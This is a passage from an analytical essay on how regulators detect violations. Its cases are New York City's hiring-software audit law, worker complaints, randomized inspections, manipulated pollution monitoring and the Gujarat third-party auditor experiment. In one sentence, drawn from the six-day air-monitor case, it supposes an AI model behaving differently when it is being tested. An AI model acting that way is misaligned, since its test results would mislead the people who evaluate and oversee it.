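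Using the median score as the cutoff can also hide disparities among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 14 are men and six are women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43, but the audit would not have to report it.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 percent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the Cornell study, where only nine of 386 ratios (2.3 percent) were that low, because the first figure counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. The 13 distinct reports in the Cornell study had an average of about 30 ratios each. If 2.3 percent of ratios are low and they are distributed at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one. The later collection therefore doesn't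 show that employers had become more candid, or rule out that the worst results went unpublished.

Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on these issues, but the team published its data and code. The team attributed only a small share of the problems to violations of the law. Most of the others could appear in an audit that followed every rule.

### The state comptroller tests the enforcement

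In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The most detailed summary is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published on the blog of DCI, the firm whose audits contained the duplicates. DCI sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but its summary agrees with the law firms' summaries on the main findings.

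DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. The comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's general hotline, with complaints about hiring software, and 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer they were reporting. Most of the calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools, and the online instructions didn't explain how to file one. The low number of complaints is therefore almost no evidence of how many employers complied.

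The other test concerned 32 companies whose published audits the Cornell and ACLU researchers had already located. DCWP had reviewed these companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Nobody has established how many of these would survive a formal investigation.

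DCWP could read the reports on the companies' websites, and it had arranged for technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. But it made little use of that help when it judged possible violations, and it did not follow its own enforcement workbook. The city therefore left some of its capacity to detect violations unused, and more money alone would not necessarily fix that.

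DCWP was also checking only employers that had come forward, so its review of the 32 companies provides no information about employers that published no audit. The comptroller's staff suggested ways to find the others, such as looking at EEOC cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission that named hiring-software vendors or their customers, but DCWP had not pursued these leads.

Accounts differ on whether the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) could have enforced the law proactively. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no proactive powers of investigation or discovery. Timko and Schmidt report that the comptroller considered proactive enforcement permissible but rarely used. Both may be right, because an agency can read websites and follow leads without the power to demand a company's hiring records.

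### DCWP's response and its first year under new leadership

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mostly on complaints. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits every year, and use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations.

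However, it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had identified, although it might look at some. Its first argument is rather weak, because an agency that waits for complaints, and whose hotline misdirects most of them, would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were common.

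Under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, DCWP then got a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 he promised to use every available tool against junk fees and subscription traps. These were his first announced priorities, and they did not include hiring software. In February DCWP announced warning letters to protect job seekers, but the letters concerned employment agencies that charge illegal fees.

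City officials have since paid more attention to hiring software. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine gave a speech proposing to enforce existing laws against harms from AI, then spoke at a City Council hearing on the technology a week later, in early October. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert dated 17 November, reports that DCWP has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its early concerns. The firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

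These changes should help DCWP find violations, but none of them is an inspection or a penalty under Local Law 144. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. In their summary, Timko and Schmidt describe such actions as rare and poorly documented, with no follow-up to make sure employers fixed the problem.

### Would better detection have produced more audits?

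Better detection can lead to more audits only among employers that the law requires to have them. Suppose 100 employers use hiring software and five post audits. Perfect enforcement would add five audits if the law's definition covers ten of those employers, or 55 if it covers 60. No published study of the New York law can distinguish between these cases.

The definition clearly explains some of the silence. Auditors complained about the definition, employers cited it, and civil society groups had predicted the problem before the law took effect. But it cannot explain the clients who paid for audits of covered tools and then withheld the results. They were breaking the law, and a regulator that checked might have caught them. Other employers may never have heard of their duties, since DCWP did little to publicise them after the law took effect.

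The definition also makes detection harder. A list of a vendor's customers would show DCWP which employers use hiring software, but not which of them give the score more weight than anything else. DCWP would have to ask each employer how its recruiters reach decisions, and the employer could describe the process in whatever way kept it exempt. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. That would bring more employers under the law and make those that post no audit much easier to find. If the number of audits then rose, it would be hard to tell whether broader coverage or easier detection was responsible.

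Weak detection better explains the defects in the audits that employers did publish. Nearly all of these employers had accepted that the law applied to them, and the comptroller's staff found far more potential violations than DCWP did among the same companies. A regulator that read the reports carefully could have demanded the missing dates and questioned the impossible ratios. But DCWP's own rules allow pooled data, unknown demographics and the use of the median, so it had no grounds to object to those.

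Better detection of violations would help least with discrimination itself, which Local Law 144 does not prohibit. An employer whose software advances Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants complies with the law once it has posted a proper audit and notified the candidates. DCWP would have no violation to find, though the EEOC or a rejected applicant might sue under other laws.

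## What do complaints reveal, and what do they miss?

Regulators get useful complaints from people who know of a harm, attribute it to a breach of the law, know where to complain and don't fear the consequences. An applicant screened out by software can sue or complain only if she suspects that something went wrong, and she usually doesn't know that the software treated her unfairly or that anybody broke a law.

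An applicant can learn very little about discrimination from a rejection alone, because most applications fail. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent fictitious applications to large companies. Within 30 days, 75 percent of the applications with distinctively white names and 77 percent of those with distinctively Black names had received no response. If employers had responded to Black-named applications at the same rate as white-named ones, about two of every 77 that got no response would have received one, and a real applicant cannot tell whether hers was one of those two.

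Breaches of New York's hiring-software law are even harder to notice. An applicant normally learns from the employer's notice that software will assess her, so if the employer sends no notice, she usually won't find out that she was owed one. If she looks for a bias audit and finds none, she can't tell whether the employer broke the law or never needed an audit, a problem known as null compliance.

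### Complaints about wages

Employees are better placed to notice underpayment because they know their hours and can read their payslips, but few report it to the government. *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026) reports that 38 percent of surveyed retail and food service workers in the United States had experienced violations of labor standards. Of those, 26.5 percent complained, mostly to management, and 1.4 percent reported the problem to a state or federal agency.

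The survey recruited workers through Facebook and Instagram and was not a probability sample, according to slides on an earlier version of the study by Costa, Schneider and Weil (2024). The percentages may therefore be inaccurate, but sampling bias would have to be enormous to account for the whole gap between 380 and five.

Weil and colleagues attribute the gap to fear of retaliation. That fear is reasonable if firms profit from retaliating. Stansbury (2021), in *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA*, estimated that a typical firm may gain from illegally firing a worker for union activity even if the firing reduces the likelihood of unionization by only 0.15 to 2 percent. In the 2026 study, workers with a union were about eight times as likely to complain to the government as workers without one. Unionized workplaces may differ in other ways, but a union can explain the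 rules to workers and make it riskier for employers to punish them.

A low complaint rate would matter less if complaints came from the industries with the most violations. David Weil and Amanda Pyles tested this in *Why Complain?* (2005) by comparing each industry's complaint rate with its estimated violation rate. They found little overlap between the industries with the most complaints and those with the most violations, according to *A Roadmap for Strategic Enforcement* (Galvin, Round and Fine, 2020). A related paper, *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, covers both wage and safety law and reports that compliance explains a relatively small percentage of complaint activity.

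Weil (2010), in *Improving Workplace Conditions Through Strategic Enforcement*, a report to the federal Wage and Hour Division, conservatively estimates that there are about 130 overtime violations for every complaint, based on a later paper with Pyles. Complaints nevertheless prompted 76 percent of the division's investigations in 2008.

Galvin and colleagues repeated the comparison for San Francisco's minimum wage from 2005 to 2018. They took complaints from the city's labor office and estimated violations from a monthly federal survey of workers. The table shows some of the industries.

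| Industry | Complaints per 10,000 workers | Estimated violations per 10,000 workers | Violations per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private households | 4 | 5,098 | 1,327 |
| Social assistance | 2 | 1,524 | 811 |
| Food manufacturing | 5 | 1,471 | 293 |
| Restaurants and bars | 80 | 2,392 | 30 |
| Construction | 14 | 677 | 49 |
| Repair and maintenance | 27 | 526 | 19 |
| Finance | 1 | 321 | 443 |

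An inspector who followed the complaints would visit repair shops far more often than food factories, although violations were almost three times as common in the factories. Complaints did point to restaurants, which had many violations. The ratio in the last column can mislead on its own, because finance has a high ratio but relatively few violations.

Four industries appeared in the top ten for both complaints and violations. That is the overlap expected by chance, since two unrelated rankings of the study's 25 industries would share four of their top ten on average. Complaints matched violations somewhat better at the low end, where six industries had few of both.

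These ratios exaggerate how many workers go without help, because one complaint can lead to back pay for a whole workforce. In the 2018–19 fiscal year, the San Francisco office resolved 278 cases under all its laws and recovered money for 6,845 workers, about 25 per case. Compared with that average, 30 violations per complaint in restaurants looks tolerable. But a household usually employs one nanny or cleaner, so a complaint there is unlikely to help anyone else. The study also could not count the complaints that some workers made to state or federal agencies instead of the city.

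An agency can also mishandle the complaints it receives. In 2009, GAO reported that its investigators had tested the Wage and Hour Division by posing as workers and employers in ten cases. The division mishandled nine, according to the Los Angeles Times (2009). In one case, four months after receiving a complaint that children were using heavy machinery at a meatpacker, officials had neither recorded it nor begun to investigate. In another, an investigator posing as a shop clerk left seven messages about a missing paycheck and never got a call back. The New York hotline similarly mishandled complaints about hiring software by misdirecting them.

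GAO's *Fair Labor Standards Act* reported that the Labor Department declined to pursue about 20 percent of wage complaints from 2014 to 2019 and didn't systematically track its reasons. The law may not have covered many of those complaints, but without that tracking the department couldn't tell how many involved real violations.

### Testing employers with fictitious applicants

A regulator can look for discrimination without waiting for a victim to notice it. Kline and colleagues selected 108 of the largest US employers and tried to apply for 125 entry-level jobs at each, all in different counties. Most jobs received eight applications, sent in pairs over several days. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers also randomized other details, such as age and work history, so that differences in qualifications would not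 explain the results.

The researchers sent 83,643 applications. Employers contacted about 24 percent of the applicants. A distinctively Black name reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9 percent of the contact rate for applicants with such names.

Discrimination was concentrated in certain companies, with the worst fifth accounting for nearly half of the contacts that Black-named applicants lost. The researchers also identified 23 companies that were very likely discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5 percent, or about one of the 23. These companies accounted for nearly 40 percent of the lost contacts.

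An average across companies can hide discrimination by individual ones. Men and women were about equally likely to hear back overall, but some companies favored men and others favored women. The gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. Even with this much data, the researchers could confidently identify only one company that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women.

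Sampling error is part of the reason discrimination at a single company is hard to detect. If a company contacts 24 percent of applicants, and researchers send 500 applications from each group, the standard error of the measured gap is about 2.7 percentage points, which is larger than the average racial gap of 2.1 points. Comparing applicants for the same job reduces the error, and the researchers also used information from the other companies to judge each one, but an individual applicant has only her own result.

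The experiment is limited as evidence about hiring software because it measured only the first response to applications for entry-level jobs. The racial gap also varied little between the outside vendors that run companies' hiring sites, so Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between employers. Similar tests could show whether software treats otherwise equal applicants differently, but not whether an employer had commissioned an audit or how much weight its recruiters gave the software's scores.

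The researchers think these statistics alone might not win a discrimination case but could help an agency choose whom to investigate. The EEOC rarely starts a case when nobody has complained. From 2016 to 2019, it averaged 13 commissioner's charges a year, which it uses to open race or sex discrimination cases itself, and 138 directed investigations a year under the age discrimination and equal pay laws. New York City's Commission on Human Rights already has a mandate to test for discrimination in hiring and housing, and has helped test employers with matched pairs of applicants.

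### Inspections that nobody asked for

Finding violations is useful only if it changes what companies do. That effect is hard to measure because inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident or a complaint. Inspected workplaces may look more dangerous than others even if the visits help. Injuries may also fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons can give highly inaccurate results, even after statistical adjustment.

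California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which largely avoids this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a congressional committee. The inspections had no discernible effect on employment, wages, sales or business survival.

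*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found an effect of the same size in a federal program that also assigned some inspections at random. It estimated that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 percent reduction. This implies that a typical workplace would otherwise have had about 27.

They then used machine learning to estimate what would have happened if the agency had inspected different workplaces. Choosing those where a visit would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many as the agency's actual choices did. Choosing the workplaces expected to have the most injuries would have done nearly as well, which suggests that an agency with decent injury data doesn't need a very sophisticated model.

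A 9 percent reduction in injuries is worthwhile, but most injuries still occur. Safety inspectors can also see a missing guardrail and order the employer to fit one, whereas an official who checks whether a company has filed an audit may never examine the hazard. The safety studies therefore support inspecting actual conditions more than checking paperwork.

Unprompted inspections may also influence companies the inspector never visits. In studies of fast food restaurants and hotels, Weil found that investigations the Wage and Hour Division started itself generally deterred other employers more than investigations prompted by complaints did. The division did not assign the two types at random, and he suggests that differences in what it communicated before and after a visit might explain the gap.

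### Using complaints to direct inspectors

Complaints are cheap to collect and can contain information that no document shows. If a manager makes employees work half an hour before they clock in, the payroll records will look correct, and an inspector may discover the practice only because somebody reports it. San Francisco's office recovered $13.4 million for workers in one year while relying heavily on complaints.

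Weil therefore proposes keeping complaints but using them more intelligently. An agency could investigate more thoroughly when a complaint comes from an industry with many violations and few complaints, since many other affected workers may have stayed silent. It could also look for connections between complaints. The Wage and Hour Division investigated about 340 hotel and motel complaints a year and treated them largely as separate cases. Sorting them by owner, brand and management company might reveal that one company's policy was causing violations in several states.

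But an agency that investigates only complaints cannot learn how common violations are among employers nobody complains about. Suppose it oversees 10,000 employers and can make 100 visits a year. It makes 80 visits in response to complaints and finds 48 violators. It makes the other 20 to randomly chosen employers that nobody has complained about, and finds four. Complaint visits find violators three times as often, so using the other 20 visits for complaints might catch eight more. However, the random visits suggest that nearly 2,000 of the employers without complaints are breaking the law. With only 20 visits the estimate is rough, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 600 to 4,300, but even 600 is far more than the 48 found through complaints.

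Complaints supplement inspections best when victims can recognize a violation and report it safely. They are a poor substitute for inspections when the harm shows up only in statistics or when the people who know about it depend on the violator for their income.

Job applicants cannot see the statistics on hiring software, so the most useful complaints would probably come from recruiters or the vendor's staff, who may know how much weight an employer gives to a score. But a recruiter who reports her employer risks her job, and she may not realize that this weight determines whether the law applies. Whistleblower channels at AI developers also rely on employees who can see what outsiders cannot.

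## How accurate are pollution reports when companies or local officials do the measuring?

Because people don't complain about pollutants they can't see, such as dissolved zinc, environmental agencies make factories measure their own discharges. In the United States, a factory that discharges wastewater into a river needs a permit, which lists the pollutants the factory must measure and specifies where, how often and with what kind of sample. At a dye works, for example, an employee might collect a composite sample once a month and send it to a laboratory. The works then enters the result in a discharge monitoring report, which a manager certifies and files with the state agency or the EPA. The works must also keep the underlying records in case an inspector asks for them.

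The agency can spot a missing report or an excessive figure without an inspection. To find a false figure, it has to send an inspector to compare the report with the laboratory's records, and the inspector cannot resample the water from last month.

Federal air quality rules also rely on self-monitoring, in this case by state and local governments, which run the monitors that determine whether their own counties meet federal limits. According to Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, a county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories, and if the failure persists, the EPA can block almost any highway project or grant there.

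Self-monitoring can mislead the regulator in three ways, only the first of which requires anyone to record a wrong number. A dye works might falsify its report, measuring 3.1 milligrams of zinc and reporting 1.9. It might adjust its behavior to the schedule, shutting down its dirtiest vat on the sampling day and truthfully reporting 1.6. Or it might have missing data because its sampler is out of order whenever the discharge is bad.

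### What firms leave out of their own audits

The Norwegian experiment that Telle analyzed tested how much firms leave out when they audit themselves. The firms imported goods such as electronics, toys and construction products, mostly from Asia, and had to follow rules on hazardous substances. The environmental agency identified nearly 2,000 of them from customs records and randomly chose some for a visit and others for a self-audit. An official filled in the audit form at each visited firm, while the self-auditing firms filled in the same form and mailed it back. Agency staff then decided whether each form showed a violation.

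The agency found violations in 54 percent of its 114 visits but only 30 percent of the 420 self-audits. Because it assigned visits and self-audits at random, violations should have been about equally common in both groups. Self-audits therefore missed at least 24 of every 54 violators, or 44 percent. The true share is probably higher, since the visiting officials presumably missed some violations too.

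Some of these firms may not have been lying. Telle notes that they may not have known the rules, and that the two types of audit may have detected different kinds of violations. The agency also didn't record how serious violations were, so the ones firms left out could have been minor.

The agency normally responds to a first violation with a warning letter and a deadline, so firms have fairly little to lose by admitting one, which may be why so many did. Telle thinks this leniency may also explain why letters announcing more frequent audits did not improve compliance, since a firm that expects a warning can wait for it before complying.

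Visits also had more effect than self-audits on firms' later compliance. Among firms the agency had not audited the year before, 41 percent had a violation. The rate was 28 percentage points lower among firms it had visited and 12 points lower among those that had audited themselves. Some of this improvement may not be real, because most of the later audits were self-audits and firms may have learned which answers to give.

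### Pollution figures in China before and after automation

China provides a clearer test of false reporting because automatic monitoring of air pollution replaced reporting by city officials, whose superiors judged them partly on their environmental results. Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu compared reported pollution at 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the switch. The switch itself would not make the air dirtier, so if the reported figures suddenly rose, the earlier ones had probably been too low.

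The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) found that reported levels of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, rose by 28.2 micrograms per cubic meter after monitoring was automated, or about 30 percent of the average after automation. Estimated levels rose in more than 70 percent of the cities, and the increase was statistically significant in 33. Under-reporting therefore seems to have been widespread before automation, though the data cannot establish it for most individual cities.

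Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and found that they held with different weather data and a different statistical model. They also found no jump in satellite measurements of airborne particles in the full sample. Online searches for face masks had tripled after automation, which suggests that residents had not known how bad the air was.

This is unusually good evidence that detection matters, because officials lost much of their ability to alter the figures while air quality stayed the same. However, it can't show how much of the change in reporting came from fear of being caught and how much from the difficulty of editing a machine's readings.

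Automatic instruments do not guarantee accurate figures when the regulated company operates them. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) studied 256 coal power plants in four provinces. The plants had to install smokestack instruments that recorded sulfur dioxide every hour, and to publish the readings online. In July 2014 the government cut the maximum concentration from 400 milligrams per cubic meter to 200 in most regions, and to 50 in heavily polluted, densely populated "key regions."

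Karplus and colleagues compared the plants' readings with satellite measurements of sulfur dioxide within 35 kilometers of each plant. They used only the 35 plants that dominated power generation in their area, so that emissions from other power stations would not obscure the result.

| Region | New limit | Change in plants' own readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key regions | 50 | −51% | No detectable change |
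| Other regions | 200 | −33% | −21% |

The percentages in the table are differences in logarithms, which exaggerate large falls. The 51 percent corresponds to an ordinary drop of about 40 percent.

Where the new limit was easier to meet, satellite readings confirmed that pollution had fallen. Satellite readings and plant reports wouldn't be expected to fall by exactly the same amount, because the satellite also detects sulfur dioxide from other sources. But in the key regions, the plants reported the largest improvement and the satellite readings showed none.

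The plants' gaps in reporting were also suspicious. When a plant's pollution controls broke down, its data often disappeared, for 19 days on average. After the deadline, plants in the key regions tended to report much better compliance when their data resumed than before the gap. Plants in other regions reported little change.

Karplus and colleagues tested several innocent explanations for the discrepancy. Emissions from nearby factories had not risen in a way that could hide the power plants' improvement, and winter heating did not account for the result. But they could not rule out that plants had shifted production to dirtier boilers that had no instruments, in which case every reading could be accurate even though the plant was as dirty as before. The key regions also provided only 190 of the 901 monthly observations, so the size of the discrepancy is quite uncertain.

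Falsification was evidently not universal, since the plants' own data showed them meeting the new limit only about half the time in key regions just after the deadline. But it may have been worthwhile for some plants, because the penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit. A plant that couldn't meet the limit therefore had good reason to alter its figures, unless the authorities were much more likely to catch the falsification than the pollution.

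### Cleaner air every sixth day

An accurate reading can also mislead if the polluter knows when the measurement will happen. Many American monitors for airborne particles collect a sample only once every six days, because staff have to change the filters by hand and a laboratory has to analyze them. In 1993, the EPA estimated that sampling every six days cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling. The EPA publishes the sampling schedule before the year begins.

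Zou used satellite images to find out how polluted the air was on the other five days. His data covered 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. The images provided an estimate of the particles in the air over each site at about 10:30 every morning, whether or not the monitor on the ground was running.

Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. It stayed level through the five unmonitored days and dipped on the sixth, when the monitors ran. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so it is hard to think of an innocent explanation. Zou found no dip around monitors that ran every day, or around those that followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When the authorities retired 490 of the six-day sites, the dip at those locations disappeared.

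The average is small because most counties had little reason to manipulate anything. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's particle level had been above the annual limit the previous month, but there was almost no gap when the air had recently been clean. The evidence from the retired sites suggests that polluters cut back on monitored days without making up for it on other days, so pollution on unmonitored days was probably close to what it would have been without monitoring.

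Zou suspects that local governments helped coordinate the cutbacks, because individual factories would rarely know when their county was close to the limit. Local agencies can issue public warnings in which they ask residents to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. But Zou estimates that the schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings. That is probably too few to explain the whole gap, and nobody has identified what else caused it.

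The readings in this case were unrepresentative, although nobody falsified anything and asking people to drive less on a smoggy day is legal. Test results for an AI model would be similarly unrepresentative if the model behaved differently when tested.

More frequent measurement seems to help a lot. Around monitors that sampled every third day, the gap was less than 0.3 percent and not statistically significant, although Zou also found signs of manipulation at some of these sites. Switching the sites that sampled every sixth day to daily sampling would have cost about $12 million more a year nationwide. Continuous monitors are gradually replacing manual ones, but at the pace Zou observed, the changeover for fine particles would not be complete until 2035.

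### Monitors that go offline

An air monitor that is supposed to run every day can still miss the most polluted days. In September 2013, New Jersey officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. Around the same time, a state air monitor on a firehouse roof in nearby Jersey City was offline for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA investigated and blamed an equipment malfunction.

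Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined whether the monitor failed more often when officials expected dirty air, as shown by 21 pollution alerts that Jersey City issued between 2007 and 2014. The monitor normally recorded data on 88 percent of days, but the figure was almost 29 percentage points lower on the day of an alert and the day before.

The incentive comes from how the EPA handles missing data. A monitor can typically miss up to 25 percent of its scheduled days each quarter, and the EPA ignores the missing days when it calculates the average. Suppose that in a 90-day quarter, fine particles are at 13 micrograms per cubic meter on 70 days and 25 on the other 20. The average is 15.7, which exceeds the annual limit of 15 that applied at the time. If the monitor is offline for the 20 bad days, the average falls to 13.0, and the monitor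 still meets the data requirement because it recorded 78 percent of its days.

Mu and colleagues applied the same test to 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. For each monitor, they repeatedly moved the alerts to random dates and calculated how often the change in its operation was at least as large as with the real dates. They flagged the monitor if this happened no more than 5 percent of the time.

About 159 monitors, or 11.7 percent, met this standard, compared with about 68 expected by chance. The excess came from monitors that recorded less data around alerts, not more. Many of the flags are still likely to be false alarms, so a flag alone is a reason to investigate, not proof of manipulation.

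The locations of the flagged monitors make chance a less plausible explanation for the whole pattern. In the Phoenix area, 23 of 86 monitors were flagged, while Chicago, Sacramento and Philadelphia had many monitors but very few flags. Monitors in counties that violated federal limits were also more likely to be flagged. Mu and colleagues used readings from nearby monitors to estimate that fine particles exceeded 15 micrograms on 23 percent of the days that flagged monitors missed.

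EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for an incoming pollution episode. The researchers reply that any such maintenance made the monitors miss the peaks they were supposed to record, so the official averages come out too low whatever the agencies intended. The researchers also got the impression that the EPA worries much less when state and local governments do this kind of thing than when companies do.

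### When self-reporting is a good sign

Companies that report violations the regulator might never have found may deserve more trust. The EPA's Audit Policy rewards such disclosures if the company also commits to policing itself. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and made this commitment later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted enforcement away from these companies, and Toffel and Short conclude that the companies had earned this.

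Inspectors who visit a company less often will also find fewer violations there. A 2008 version of the study helps address this problem because it reports a decline in abnormal events that released toxic pollution. These events can occur whether or not an inspector visits. But if regulators learned of the releases from the facilities themselves, part of the problem would remain.

In that version, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of improvement only among facilities that already had clean records, and none among those with a history of problems. A regulator that was equally lenient with every self-reporter would therefore risk relaxing scrutiny of the facilities that needed it most. It needs past inspections to tell the two groups apart.

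Continued inspection also seems to matter after a company has promised to police itself. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, which describes research on hundreds of facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, Short says that watching such companies works better than warning them.

These results are compatible with Telle's, because the American companies chose to report their own violations, whereas the Norwegian agency ordered randomly selected firms to audit themselves. A voluntary disclosure reveals much more about a company than a form that every company has to file, which is what audit mandates produce.

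### What would an annual audit catch?

An annual auditor has the best chance of catching false reporting, by comparing the plant's reports with the laboratory's records. This comparison won't reveal tampering that happened before the laboratory received the sample, because the reports and records will match.

A scheduled audit would usually miss what a dye works does on other days, because the works can prepare for the audit just as it prepares for scheduled sampling. The auditor would do better to examine production logs and purchases of treatment chemicals for days when nobody took a sample. Those records might reveal that the works dyed the same amount of cloth all month but ran its treatment plant properly only on sampling days. But the auditor would need permission to see them, and a mandate that requires only a measurement gives the auditor no reason to seek it.

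Missing data is easy to see but hard to interpret. An auditor who checked only whether a monitor had met the 75 percent requirement would have approved many gaps that fell on the dirtiest days. Comparing the gaps with pollution alerts would be more informative, but Jersey City had only about three usable alerts a year, and a monitor failure during two of them could easily be bad luck. Mu and colleagues needed several years of data to see a pattern at one monitor, and Zou needed more than a thousand sites to detect a 1.6 percent difference.

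Regulators are therefore better placed than individual auditors to find these distortions, because they can combine reports from many companies and years and compare them with a source the companies don't control. This work requires analysts more than inspectors. The satellite images and pollution alerts already existed, and academics were the ones who thought to compare them with the official record.

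### Paying someone else to measure

A regulator could also have an outsider do the measuring instead of the company or city. China tried this because cities had found ways to interfere with its automatic stations. Some sprayed water near the sensors, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government put six private firms in charge of nearly all of the country's 1,497 national stations. It chose the firms and paid all their operating costs so that they would not depend on the cities they monitored.

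The cities found another way to pay the six firms that monitored their pollution. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) examined other government contracts that cities awarded to these firms. Before the reform, the chance that a city had given a contract to the firm that would later monitor it was 12.5 percent. After the reform, the chance that a city had given its monitor a contract was 16.6 percentage points higher. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted.

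After a city signed such a contract, the pollution its stations reported fell, but satellite readings did not change. Penalties for air pollution also became less common for companies within 15 kilometers of a station, while penalties for noise and water pollution did not. By a rough calculation, these contracts cancelled 65 to 130 percent of any improvement the reform had brought in the cities that signed them.

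The cities chose when to sign these contracts, so the study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomized experiment. But an honest business relationship would not explain why only the ground readings improved. The central government had never barred the firms from bidding for other work in the cities they monitored. Fisman and colleagues speculate that a ban might have discouraged the firms from taking on the monitoring.

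## What happened when Gujarat changed how pollution auditors were hired, paid and checked?

China's central government paid its monitoring firms itself, but cities could still win them over with other contracts. The pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, let researchers go further. For two years, at randomly selected plants, they changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and how often anyone repeated their measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results, which are probably the strongest evidence on what happens when companies hire their own auditors.

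### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996, to make up for the failure of the board's inspections, the state's High Court required the plants likely to pollute most to have an outside audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who was supposed to visit in each of three seasons, sample the wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the plant and the board.

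The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, could take on at most 15 plants a year and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row. If the board found a report inaccurate, it could decertify the auditor and void the auditor's other reports. It could also close a plant that filed no audit and cut off its water and electricity.

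Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed a price reported paying an average of about $480. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly $800, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples. The board distrusted the reports and reviewed them only as a formality, which gave auditors even less reason to do the work.

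An association of dye manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the scheme, and industry complained that the board never followed up on the audits. The court refused the request. It ordered the board to act on the reports and not let the data "collect dust in the archives of its office", TaxGuru reported.

The board punished plants when it had evidence it trusted. In the year before the experiment, it cited about a quarter of the plants in the study for violations and cut off the utilities of about 10 percent. Gujarat is a good place to test the effect of better information because the limits were specific and the board imposed penalties.

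### Four changes at once

The study covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

Each plant under the new rules had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Engineering colleges then backchecked a random 20 percent of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew how likely a backcheck was but not when it would happen. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so the average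 stayed at $900.

The higher fee exceeded the usual price by about $420, which would not cover the extra $520 or so that an auditor who had previously measured nothing would have to spend on travel, sampling and laboratory work.

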